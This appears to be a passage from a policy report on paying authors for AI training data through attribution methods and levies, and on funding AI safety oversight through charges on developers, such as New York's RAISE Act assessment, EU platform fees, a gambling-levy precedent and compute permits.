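Nobody can afford to measure each work's effect on a commercial model by retraining without it, because a corpus of nine million works would need nine million more training runs. Training also involves chance, so two runs on identical data produce slightly different models, and that variation could easily hide the effect of one book. Even a perfect measurement can undervalue a work. If a fan site reproduces a novel's best pages, removing only the novel or only the fan site changes the model little, so each would earn almost nothing for text that the model did learn from.

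Researchers therefore use shortcuts based on gradients. A gradient lists, for every weight in the model, how a small change in that weight would affect the model's error on a given text. Training works by adjusting the weights according to these lists. If the novel and the shipwreck passage call for similar adjustments, training on the novel probably made the passage more likely. The usual score is therefore proportional to a measure of similarity:

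score(z, h) ∝ sim(∇L(z), ∇L(h))

Here z is a piece of training text, h is a generated token together with the text before it, L is the model's error and ∇L is the gradient. A gradient for a model with 70 billion weights takes about 140 gigabytes, and storing one for each of nine million works would take more than a million terabytes. Two common methods, TRAK and LoGra, compress the gradients to make the comparison feasible.

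To turn scores into money, an assessor can rank all the training examples for each generated token and pay the top k equally. The share of the payment that goes to a group of authors, C, is then the average over all tokens of:

(number of the authors' examples in the top k) / k

Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026), in *FU-AUTHOR*, tested whether a developer could reduce this share without cheating. They trained a very small language model on 20 popular books that are out of copyright. They treated 15 of the books as belonging to authors who had to be paid and the other five as free to the developer, and repeated the test with five different divisions of the books. They gave the assessor ideal conditions, with authentic copies of the data and the exact model that produced each output. The developer could not see the scores or learn which method the assessor used.

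They then changed the trained model. In one version they fine-tuned it (trained it further) on the 15 authors' books. In others they also made it "unlearn" the five free books by training it in reverse on them. A model's gradients are small for text it predicts well and large for text it predicts badly, and the scoring methods tend to favor large gradients. Learning the authors' books better should therefore make those books look less influential.

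| Version of the model | Next token predicted correctly in the authors' books | Style recognized as the right book | Authors' share of $1 (TRAK) | Authors' share of $1 (LoGra) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.1% | 67.4% | $0.72 | $0.72 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.5% | 82.4% | $0.65 | $0.67 |
| Fine-tuned, weak unlearning | 58.0% | 79.2% | $0.47 | $0.61 |
| Fine-tuned, strong unlearning | 48.4% | 82.1% | $0.26 | $0.60 |

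The prediction held in every version. In a separate test with the *Star Wars* screenplay, the model kept writing about Luke and the Death Star while George Lucas's share fell from 45 cents to 10 cents.

Keating and colleagues say that the developer gets more value from the authors while paying them less. Their evidence that the developer gets more value is mixed. After the changes, another language model that judged the style of the output matched it to the right book more often. But the altered models became worse at predicting unseen passages from the same books, by 20 percentage points after the strongest change. No company would damage a commercial model that badly to save on royalties. Fine-tuning alone is more realistic, and it reduced authors' income by 7% to 9%. The test also used only twenty books and a tiny model, so it is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a system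 like ChatGPT.

The difference between the two columns of payments is more troubling, because authors would get 26 cents under TRAK and 60 cents under LoGra for the same model and outputs. No one can show which figure is right without the retraining that both methods were meant to avoid. Random errors would even out over millions of answers, but a bias that the developer can influence through routine decisions would not.

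Balan and colleagues point out that some attribution methods for images measure how much an output resembles a training picture, which doesn't show that the picture caused it. Methods that do test causes have not scaled to billions of items. Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, write that attribution of text has so far produced "more questions than answers", starting with which parts of an answer need attribution. Most sentences in a chatbot's reply draw on thousands of texts without depending on any particular one.

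Attribution could still help in a smaller setting. A service that generates songs from a licensed catalog can list every work it used, and STIM's contract has a fallback for outputs that the software cannot trace. A CMO could also analyze a sample of outputs once a year to adjust how it divides a blanket fee, much as societies once used surveys of what schools photocopied. A royalty on each answer from a general chatbot would require far more accurate attribution than tests have shown so far.

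### Why retrieval is easier

The calculation that is impossible for training takes very little compute for retrieval. If a chatbot wrote an answer from ten web pages, the developer can remove one page, generate the answer again and see what changes. Testing all ten pages takes ten extra answers and no training. Duplicates are still a problem, because two newspapers that report the same fact would each look dispensable, but an assessor can also remove both pages together.

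Most schemes would not need even that. The website's server and the developer's crawler both record each fetch, so an auditor can compare the two sets of records, and neither party controls both. Uses after the fetch are harder to verify because only the developer logs them. A contract can let the publisher audit that log, as other royalty contracts commonly do. The publisher can also put test questions to the chatbot and check whether the log includes its answers.

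Some matching problems remain. A news agency's story may appear on 300 newspaper sites, and a payment to the site that supplied the page may not reach the agency. Newspapers and agencies can settle this in their contracts because they already know each other. For amateur writers, the site's terms of service decide who gets the money, regardless of what the log records.

Sag thinks licensing cannot work for training but accepts that there is a case for it in retrieval, where answers often quote or closely paraphrase the source. The disagreement over feasibility is therefore mostly about training.

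### Models trained abroad

A country's copyright law generally applies only to copying that takes place there. If a developer copies German novels onto servers in Texas, American law governs the copying, and the developer doesn't need a German license for it. Getty Images ran into this problem when it sued Stability AI in London over the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about training for lack of evidence that the training had happened in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court also rejected the argument that the model itself was an infringing copy, because the model did not store Getty's photographs. The Munich court reached the opposite result for lyrics that OpenAI's models had memorized, so a CMO that wants to charge for foreign training currently has a better chance in Germany than in England.

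The EU has tried to close the gap through its AI Act. According to *Removing Copyright Obstacles to AI Training While Ensuring Author Remuneration*, the act is meant to have a "Brussels effect", with developers respecting European opt-outs wherever they train. The statement that the place of training does not matter is in the act's preamble, which guides interpretation but creates no obligations. The binding article requires developers that sell in the EU to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, but it keeps the money. If a developer training in Texas ignored an author's opt-out, she would still need a court to accept her claim.

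A levy on the sale of AI services does not depend on where the copying happened. Governments already tax foreign companies on digital services by the location of the customer, and EU countries have collected value-added tax from consumers this way since 2015. Business customers complicate the calculation. A bank in Stockholm might buy software from a company in Boston that relies on a model from a developer in San Francisco. The developer bills the Boston company and records no Swedish revenue. Swedish legislators would have to charge the Boston company instead, or require it to report how much of its use of the model came from Sweden.

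Charging for retrieval doesn't require a rule about territory, because a publisher in Hamburg can refuse to deliver a page to a crawler from any country until the developer pays. This doesn't protect pages once they have left the site, or copies on other people's servers.

A country that collects a levy from foreign developers may also have to pay foreign authors. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that member states may not exclude performers from outside Europe from the payment that broadcasters owe for playing records, and that only the EU legislature could limit their share. Senftleben uses this payment as a model for his levy. If the court's reasoning applied to an AI levy, much of the money that Germany collected could go to American authors and publishers, because so much training text is in English. A German novelist would get nothing from the same model's sales in the United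 States, which has no such levy.

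## Could the charge also pay for AI safety research and oversight?

A government that charges AI developers could spend some of the money on research into preventing serious harm from AI systems and on public bodies that test models and enforce rules. It could reserve part of a copyright levy for this purpose. It could bill developers for what their regulator spends, as New York will from January 2027. It could also tax AI separately or sell permits for computing power, and earmark the proceeds.

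### What would 1% raise?

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to Fortune's November report on a securities filing, and OpenAI's was $10 billion, according to The Next Web. A 1% charge on both would have raised $270 million that quarter, or $1.08 billion over a year at the same revenue.

The public bodies that test AI models cost much less. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) reports that Congress provided at least $55 million for AI research at NIST, the federal standards agency, in fiscal year 2026, with up to $10 million for its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST has requested $73 million for 2027, partly to expand the center. The British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, has had roughly £66 million a year, or about $90 million. One quarter of the 1% charge would pay for the British institute for three years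 or the American center for 27. A charge of 0.1% would cover both every year, with a little left over.

But no single government could collect all of this. If Britain charged 1% on British sales only, and those sales made up 4% of the two companies' revenue (an invented share), it would collect about $43 million a year, half of what its institute costs. Other countries would benefit from the institute's research without paying for it.

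The yield also depends on how a company counts sales through partners. Suppose a bank pays a cloud company $100 to use a developer's model, and the cloud company keeps $30. Under a 1% charge, the developer owes $1 if it reports the full $100 as revenue, or 70 cents if it reports only the $70 it receives. Anthropic counts such sales in full. The $70 billion in annualized revenue that news outlets reported for OpenAI in September 2026 also counted them in full, but Axios found in October that the company's own figure was about $20 billion lower. A 1% charge on OpenAI would bring in $700 million or about $500 million a year, depending on the method.

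A charge on the lower figure would also encourage developers to sell through partners. Legislators could avoid this by charging a percentage of what the customer pays, whoever sends the bill.

### Taking a share of a copyright levy

France and Austria already spend part of a copyright levy on purposes other than paying individual rightsholders. French law requires CMOs to spend 25% of the private copying money they receive on new work, live performance, arts education and training for artists, according to the culture ministry's answer to a member of parliament (Assemblée nationale, *Aides à la création artistique*). The rule dates from 1985 (IP-Watch, *EU high court upholds private copy levies*, 2013). According to a French Ministry of Culture report, the CMOs spend €100 million to €120 million a year on cultural projects, about €75 million of it from private copying.

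The rule costs most recipients little. Half of them received less than €80 from the levy in 2020. If the CMOs had distributed the quarter set aside for culture in the same proportions, someone who got €80 would have received about €27 more.

The money has not always gone where legislators intended. In its answer, the ministry acknowledged that the record producers' CMOs had concentrated their grants on established producers and artists who did not seem to need them. The budget can also fall despite the legal guarantee. French CMOs must spend on culture any royalties they can't distribute, such as those whose owner they have not found within five years. In 2020, the EU court ruled that countries may not exclude foreign performers from broadcast payments, which reduced this source of money. The ruling and the pandemic left the cultural budgets in 2021 more than a quarter below their 2018 level.

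Austria reserves half of its private copying levy, after administrative costs, for social and cultural institutions. Amazon refused to pay the levy on recording media it sold to Austrian customers, and the Austrian supreme court asked whether rightsholders could still claim compensation if half of it never reached them directly. In *Amazon v Austro-Mechana* (2013), the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) answered that they could. Compensation does not have to be in cash, and nobody can tell which works people copied, so some imprecision is unavoidable.

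But the CJEU required the institutions to actually benefit the people entitled to the levy and not to exclude foreigners. The court added that granting benefits to anyone else would defeat the purpose of the levy, which is to compensate the people harmed by private copying.

Breaking these conditions could endanger the levy itself. When the case returned to Austria for judges to examine how the money was shared out, a court of first instance initially found Amazon not liable, according to CEATL, a European council of literary translators' associations.

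Funding an AI safety institute from a copyright levy would fail the CJEU's test, because safer AI would benefit rightsholders only as much as everybody else. Some kinds of oversight serve rightsholders in particular, such as checking whether a developer trained on pirate copies, testing whether a model repeats protected text, or improving data attribution. On this reasoning, a levy could pay for that work, but not for testing whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon.

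The ruling interprets the private copying rules of 2001, so it would not automatically apply to a new levy on AI. EU legislators could write a law with two purposes. The same problem would arise if they also used the levy to justify an exception to copyright, because rightsholders must get enough in return under the Berne Convention's three-step test. If developers paid 1.5% of revenue and a third of that went to safety research, a court would have to judge the exception by the remaining 1% of revenue.

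Legislators could instead impose two charges, each with its own rate and purpose, and have one office collect both. Developers would fill in one form, and rightsholders could see how much of the money was theirs.

Royalties that nobody claims would be easier to divert, since no identifiable author loses a payment. But a safety institute funded by unclaimed royalties would get more money when CMOs did a worse job of finding authors.

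### Billing developers for their regulator

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires the largest developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. Developers of frontier models, the most computationally demanding ones, must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the act, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

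Section 1428 of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* makes the developers pay for that office:

1. A company is liable if it has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.
2. Before it develops, deploys or operates such a model in New York, the company must file a statement that names its main owners and contacts, and pay its share. It renews the statement every two years, or sooner if something important changes.
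3. The department works out what it costs to administer the law, including indirect costs, and divides the total among the companies "in pro rata shares".
4. If a company fails to pay on time, the office can hold a hearing and levy an amount equal to what the company owes. Failing to file the statement costs $1,000 a day.

The act does not specify what the shares should be proportional to. Suppose the office costs $10 million a year and only Anthropic and OpenAI pay, though several other companies would too. The last row of the table assumes that counting partner sales in full would raise OpenAI's quarterly revenue by 40%, the same increase as for its annualized revenue.

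| How the office divides the cost | Anthropic pays | OpenAI pays |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | $5.0 million | $5.0 million |
| By third-quarter revenue | $6.3 million | $3.7 million |
| By third-quarter revenue, with partner sales counted in full for both | $5.5 million | $4.5 million |

Accounting methods are less of a problem here than under a percentage charge. They change how the companies split the bill, but the office still gets its $10 million and doesn't have to work out how much each company earned in New York.

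The assessment can pay only for administering the act. That includes reading incident reports, reviewing summaries of the risks from developers' internal use of their models, writing regulations, and producing an annual report from 2028. The office could presumably hire engineers who understand the reports. It could not use the money for grants to university researchers, because the act does not include making grants among its duties.

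The assessment could also be short-lived. Wiley Rein notes that the act conflicts with the Trump administration's efforts to replace state AI laws with federal legislation. If Congress overrode the act, New York would lose the office's funding along with the rules it enforces.

### The EU's fee on large platforms

The EU has run a similar system since 2023 under its Digital Services Act. The act sets special rules for online platforms and search engines that reach at least 10% of the EU's population each month, and the Commission charges the companies that run them an annual fee to cover the cost of supervision. The system now applies to an AI company because the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026, according to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*.

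The Commission divides the cost of supervision mainly by each service's average number of monthly users. Storyboard18's *Meta and TikTok win EU legal battle over Digital Services Act fee* reports that the Commission charged Meta and TikTok 0.05% of their worldwide net income, the most the act allows. A limit based on profit can raise money from Meta but would raise little from most AI companies. OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web, and a company with no profit would owe nothing. The Commission could therefore end up using fees from profitable social networks to supervise ChatGPT closely.

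Meta and TikTok challenged the fee in court, arguing that the method placed a disproportionate burden on them. In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025) and Meta's parallel case, the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's decisions on the 2023 fees, but on narrower grounds. The Commission had set out its method for counting users in individual decisions addressed to each company. The court held that the method was essential to the fee and so belonged in a delegated act, a general regulation that the European Parliament and the member states can block.

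The companies won little beyond that. The judges found no error in the companies' obligation to pay for 2023, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU court annuls decision on DSA fees*. They also left the annulled decisions in force temporarily, according to the CJEU's press release *Digital Services Act* (2025).

New York's legislature left out the same element, and the office would invite a similar challenge under American administrative law if it simply sent each developer an invoice. The RAISE Act lets the office make regulations, so it can publish a formula before it sends the first bills.

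### Paying for research as well

Britain's levy on gambling companies pays for research and services that a cost-recovery fee would not cover. Until 2025, operators had to contribute each year to organizations working on gambling harm, under a system the government calls voluntary. Since April 2025 they have paid a fixed percentage of their gross gambling yield, the money they keep after paying out winnings. According to the government's guidance, *Statutory gambling levy*, online operators pay 1.1%, casinos and betting shops pay 0.5%, and operators of some smaller activities pay as little as 0.1%.

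The levy raised just under £120 million in its first year. In a written statement to Parliament, Murray (2025), a culture minister, called it "independent and sustainable funding". The government has fixed how to divide it:

- 20% goes to research, mostly through the national research funder, UKRI.
- 30% goes to prevention, through the health department's Office for Health Improvement and Disparities (OHID) in England and the Scottish and Welsh governments.
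- 50% goes to treatment, through the National Health Service in England and the same two governments.

The gambling regulator collects the money but keeps only a small part of the research share. The companies have no say in who receives a grant. In November 2026 OHID provisionally allocated £39.7 million to 40 voluntary and community organizations (Evans 2026, *OHID expands gambling-harm funding to £39.7 million across 40 organisations*).

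| | New York's assessment | EU platform fee | British gambling levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Platforms and search engines that reach 10% of the EU's population | Licensed gambling operators |
| What determines the total | The regulator's costs | The regulator's costs | A percentage of yield |
| How companies share it | "Pro rata", with no formula yet | By monthly users, up to 0.05% of net income | 0.1% to 1.1% of yield, by type of gambling |
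| What it pays for | Administering the act | Supervision | Research, prevention and treatment |

The British levy takes about 0.7% of the industry's yield overall. Charging Anthropic and OpenAI the same percentage of their revenue would raise roughly $750 million a year, more than seven times the combined budgets of CAISI and the AI Security Institute. A legislature that copied the British model for AI would need a much lower rate, or a plan for spending far more on safety than any government does now.

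### Taxing or auctioning computing power

Some proposals would charge developers for training large models, both to raise money and to discourage the riskiest training. A 2023 proposal called "data taxation" has an explicit formula:

Tax = Φ(P, D_f) − Φ(P, D_i)

Φ(P, D) = max(P × D × γ − cap, 0)

P is the number of parameters, or weights, in the model. D is the amount of training data in bytes, either at the start of the new training (D_i) or at the end (D_f). The price γ varies with the type of data, and the cap exempts small models. The formula subtracts the tax on earlier data, so a company that improves an existing model pays only for what it adds. The subtraction also stops a developer from dividing one large training run into many small ones that each fall below the cap.

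The proposal sets γ so that GPT-3, the model behind the first ChatGPT, would owe $1 billion. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 45 terabytes of text, so γ is about 1.27 × 10⁻¹⁶ dollars. At that rate, a model for detecting skin cancer, with 800,000 parameters and 7.2 gigabytes of images, would owe 73 cents. The charge multiplies the number of parameters by the amount of data, so it is far higher for large general models than for small specialized ones.

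The result depends heavily on how the tax authority counts data, though. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 reports that filtering cut the model's web crawl from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes. If the authority counted only the filtered text at the same price, the tax would fall from $1 billion to about $13 million. The formula also misses training in which a model learns by attempting tasks, which takes a lot of computing power but little outside data.

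Under the proposal, the proceeds would go to safety research or social programs, but the tax is mainly meant to slow progress toward AI with general, human-level abilities. These aims conflict because a tax high enough to stop companies from training large models would raise almost nothing.

A flat price also suits pollution better than it suits AI. A thousand cars do about a thousand times as much damage as one, so each driver should pay the same. With AI, the first company to train a much more capable model may create most of the new danger, while the tenth company to reach that level may add little. A tax that reflected this would charge more the further a model exceeded the best existing ones.

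In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, proposes limiting the total computing power that developers may use for high-stakes training runs in a given period, instead of setting a price. Developers would need permits for each run and could trade them. The number of permits would depend on risk, as judged by independent evaluators.

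Suppose a training run needs 30 permits at the standard rate and each permit sells for $2 million. A developer with strong safeguards might need only 24 permits and pay $48 million, while one with weak safeguards might need 45 and pay $90 million. The $42 million difference would give developers a financial reason to invest in better safeguards even if nobody forced them to.

Christoph would spend the revenue from auctioning permits on auditors, evaluation facilities and other safety work in countries that lack them. This would partly solve the free-rider problem, since countries without AI companies would receive money as well as benefit from the research. But the revenue would be unsteady. Christoph takes the EU's carbon market as his model, and he notes that the EU issued too many permits and prices crashed before regulators tightened the limit. An audit office that relied on permit sales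 would have had to lay off staff during the crash.

His scheme would also put a lot of pressure on evaluators, whose judgment in this example would be worth $42 million to a single company. Christoph acknowledges other difficulties, such as deciding which runs count as high-stakes and stopping developers from splitting a run into smaller pieces. He also grants that computing power is not the same as harm.

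Faivre and Cen compare a wider range of taxes without recommending one. They advise matching the tax base to the purpose. A tax meant to change behavior should fall as close as possible to the harmful activity, whereas one meant to pay for oversight can fall on profits or revenue. By that standard, a legislature that mainly wants money for safety has little reason to base the tax on computing power.

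They also point to a practical advantage in the United States. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, but Congress can pass tax legislation with a simple majority through budget reconciliation. A tax that funds AI oversight might therefore pass where a law regulating AI would not. However, Congress can spend the revenue on anything unless the statute earmarks it, and earmarking makes the money harder to redirect as needs change.

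### Would the industry control its overseers?

The most common worry about industry funding is that a safety institute will go easy on the companies that pay for it. AI developers would be unusually powerful payers because there are so few of them. If Anthropic and OpenAI were charged in proportion to their third-quarter revenue, Anthropic would pay 63% of the total.

How much influence a company gains by funding safety research and oversight depends on what it can decide. If funding is voluntary, a company can reduce its contribution after a critical report. If the law fixes the amount and a public body chooses the projects, as in Britain's gambling levy, the company can only lobby for a different law. Lobbying is still a risk. Faivre and Cen note that AI companies are wealthy and well organized, while the people who would benefit from the spending are scattered, so legislators may write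 narrow tax bases and generous exemptions.

Government funding has risks too, because annual appropriations depend on politicians who may lose interest in AI safety or come under pressure from the same companies. Faivre and Cen cite the sector-specific fees that help fund American tobacco regulation as a precedent for charging an industry for its own oversight. CAISI's $10 million shows how little annual appropriations can provide. A stable charge would also let an institute plan more than a year ahead.

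A second worry is that the institute's income would grow with the activity it is supposed to restrain. Britain's gambling yield reached a record £17.5 billion in the 2025/26 financial year, according to Tupikova (2026), in *UK Gambling Yield Hit a Record £17.5bn*. Online casinos' yield rose 14.8% to £5.7 billion. At the 1.1% rate, that growth adds about £8 million a year to the levy, half of which goes to treating gambling harm. A charity that depends on this money has a reason to want treatment to expand and less reason to want gambling to shrink.

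The conflict would be sharper in AI, because safety bodies may have to recommend that a company delay or withdraw a model. If a regulator had kept Anthropic's models off the market for the third quarter of 2026, a 1% charge would have raised $100 million instead of $270 million. New York avoids this conflict by setting its assessment to cover the office's costs, whatever the companies earn. If the office drove one developer out of the state, the others would make up the difference, though they might complain.

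Cost recovery works less well for research, which has no natural cost to recover. A legislature could instead fund research with a percentage charge, give the institute a fixed budget and put the rest in a reserve. With a 1% charge on the two companies and a research budget of $300 million, the reserve would grow by $780 million in the first year. That would let the institute run for more than two and a half years without income, long enough to recommend a pause and keep operating until it ended.

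Supporters of percentage charges reply that when AI companies earn more, their products usually reach more people and do more consequential things, so overseeing them takes more work. This justifies a budget that rises over time, but it doesn't require the budget to fall whenever sales do.

### Who else has a claim on the money?

Creators' groups would have good reason to resist sharing a levy with safety bodies. They can argue that developers owe them for works already used, and that a government that wants safety research should pay for it from taxes. They have CMOs, lawyers and decades of experience lobbying in Brussels. If creators and safety bodies shared one pool, creators would probably win most disputes about how to divide it.

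The principle of spending the levy outside culture is a bigger obstacle than the sums involved. A levy of 1.5% on Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue, within the range that Mistral's representatives have suggested, would raise $1.62 billion a year if it applied to all their sales. Funding CAISI and the AI Security Institute at their current size would take about 6% of that. France already diverts 25% of its private copying levy, but that money still goes to culture.

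Credits for license payments would also make creators and safety research compete for money, though less visibly. Faivre and Cen suggest that a tax on AI could exempt companies that take part in schemes to pay creators. Suppose that developers owed 1% of revenue for safety research but could subtract whatever they paid for licenses. Each dollar they subtracted would reduce research funding by a dollar, and a developer that spent at least 1% of its revenue on licenses would contribute nothing. Such a credit makes sense against a copyright levy, because both payments compensate rightsholders, but not against a safety charge, because a model trained on licensed novels can be as dangerous as one trained on pirated ones.

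Workers and local communities want a share too. Faivre and Cen list several American proposals, including Senator Bernie Sanders's one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in stock, to start a public wealth fund. Another is Senator Mark Kelly's plan for a fund to support workers, infrastructure and environmental repair. Virginia has approved a tax on data centers' electricity use. Each new charge makes the next one harder to pass, and users may pay much of the total through higher prices.

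A narrow fee like New York's is easier to reserve for oversight. It raises too little to attract rival claims, and it covers the cost of reading incident reports, which nobody else can claim to be owed.
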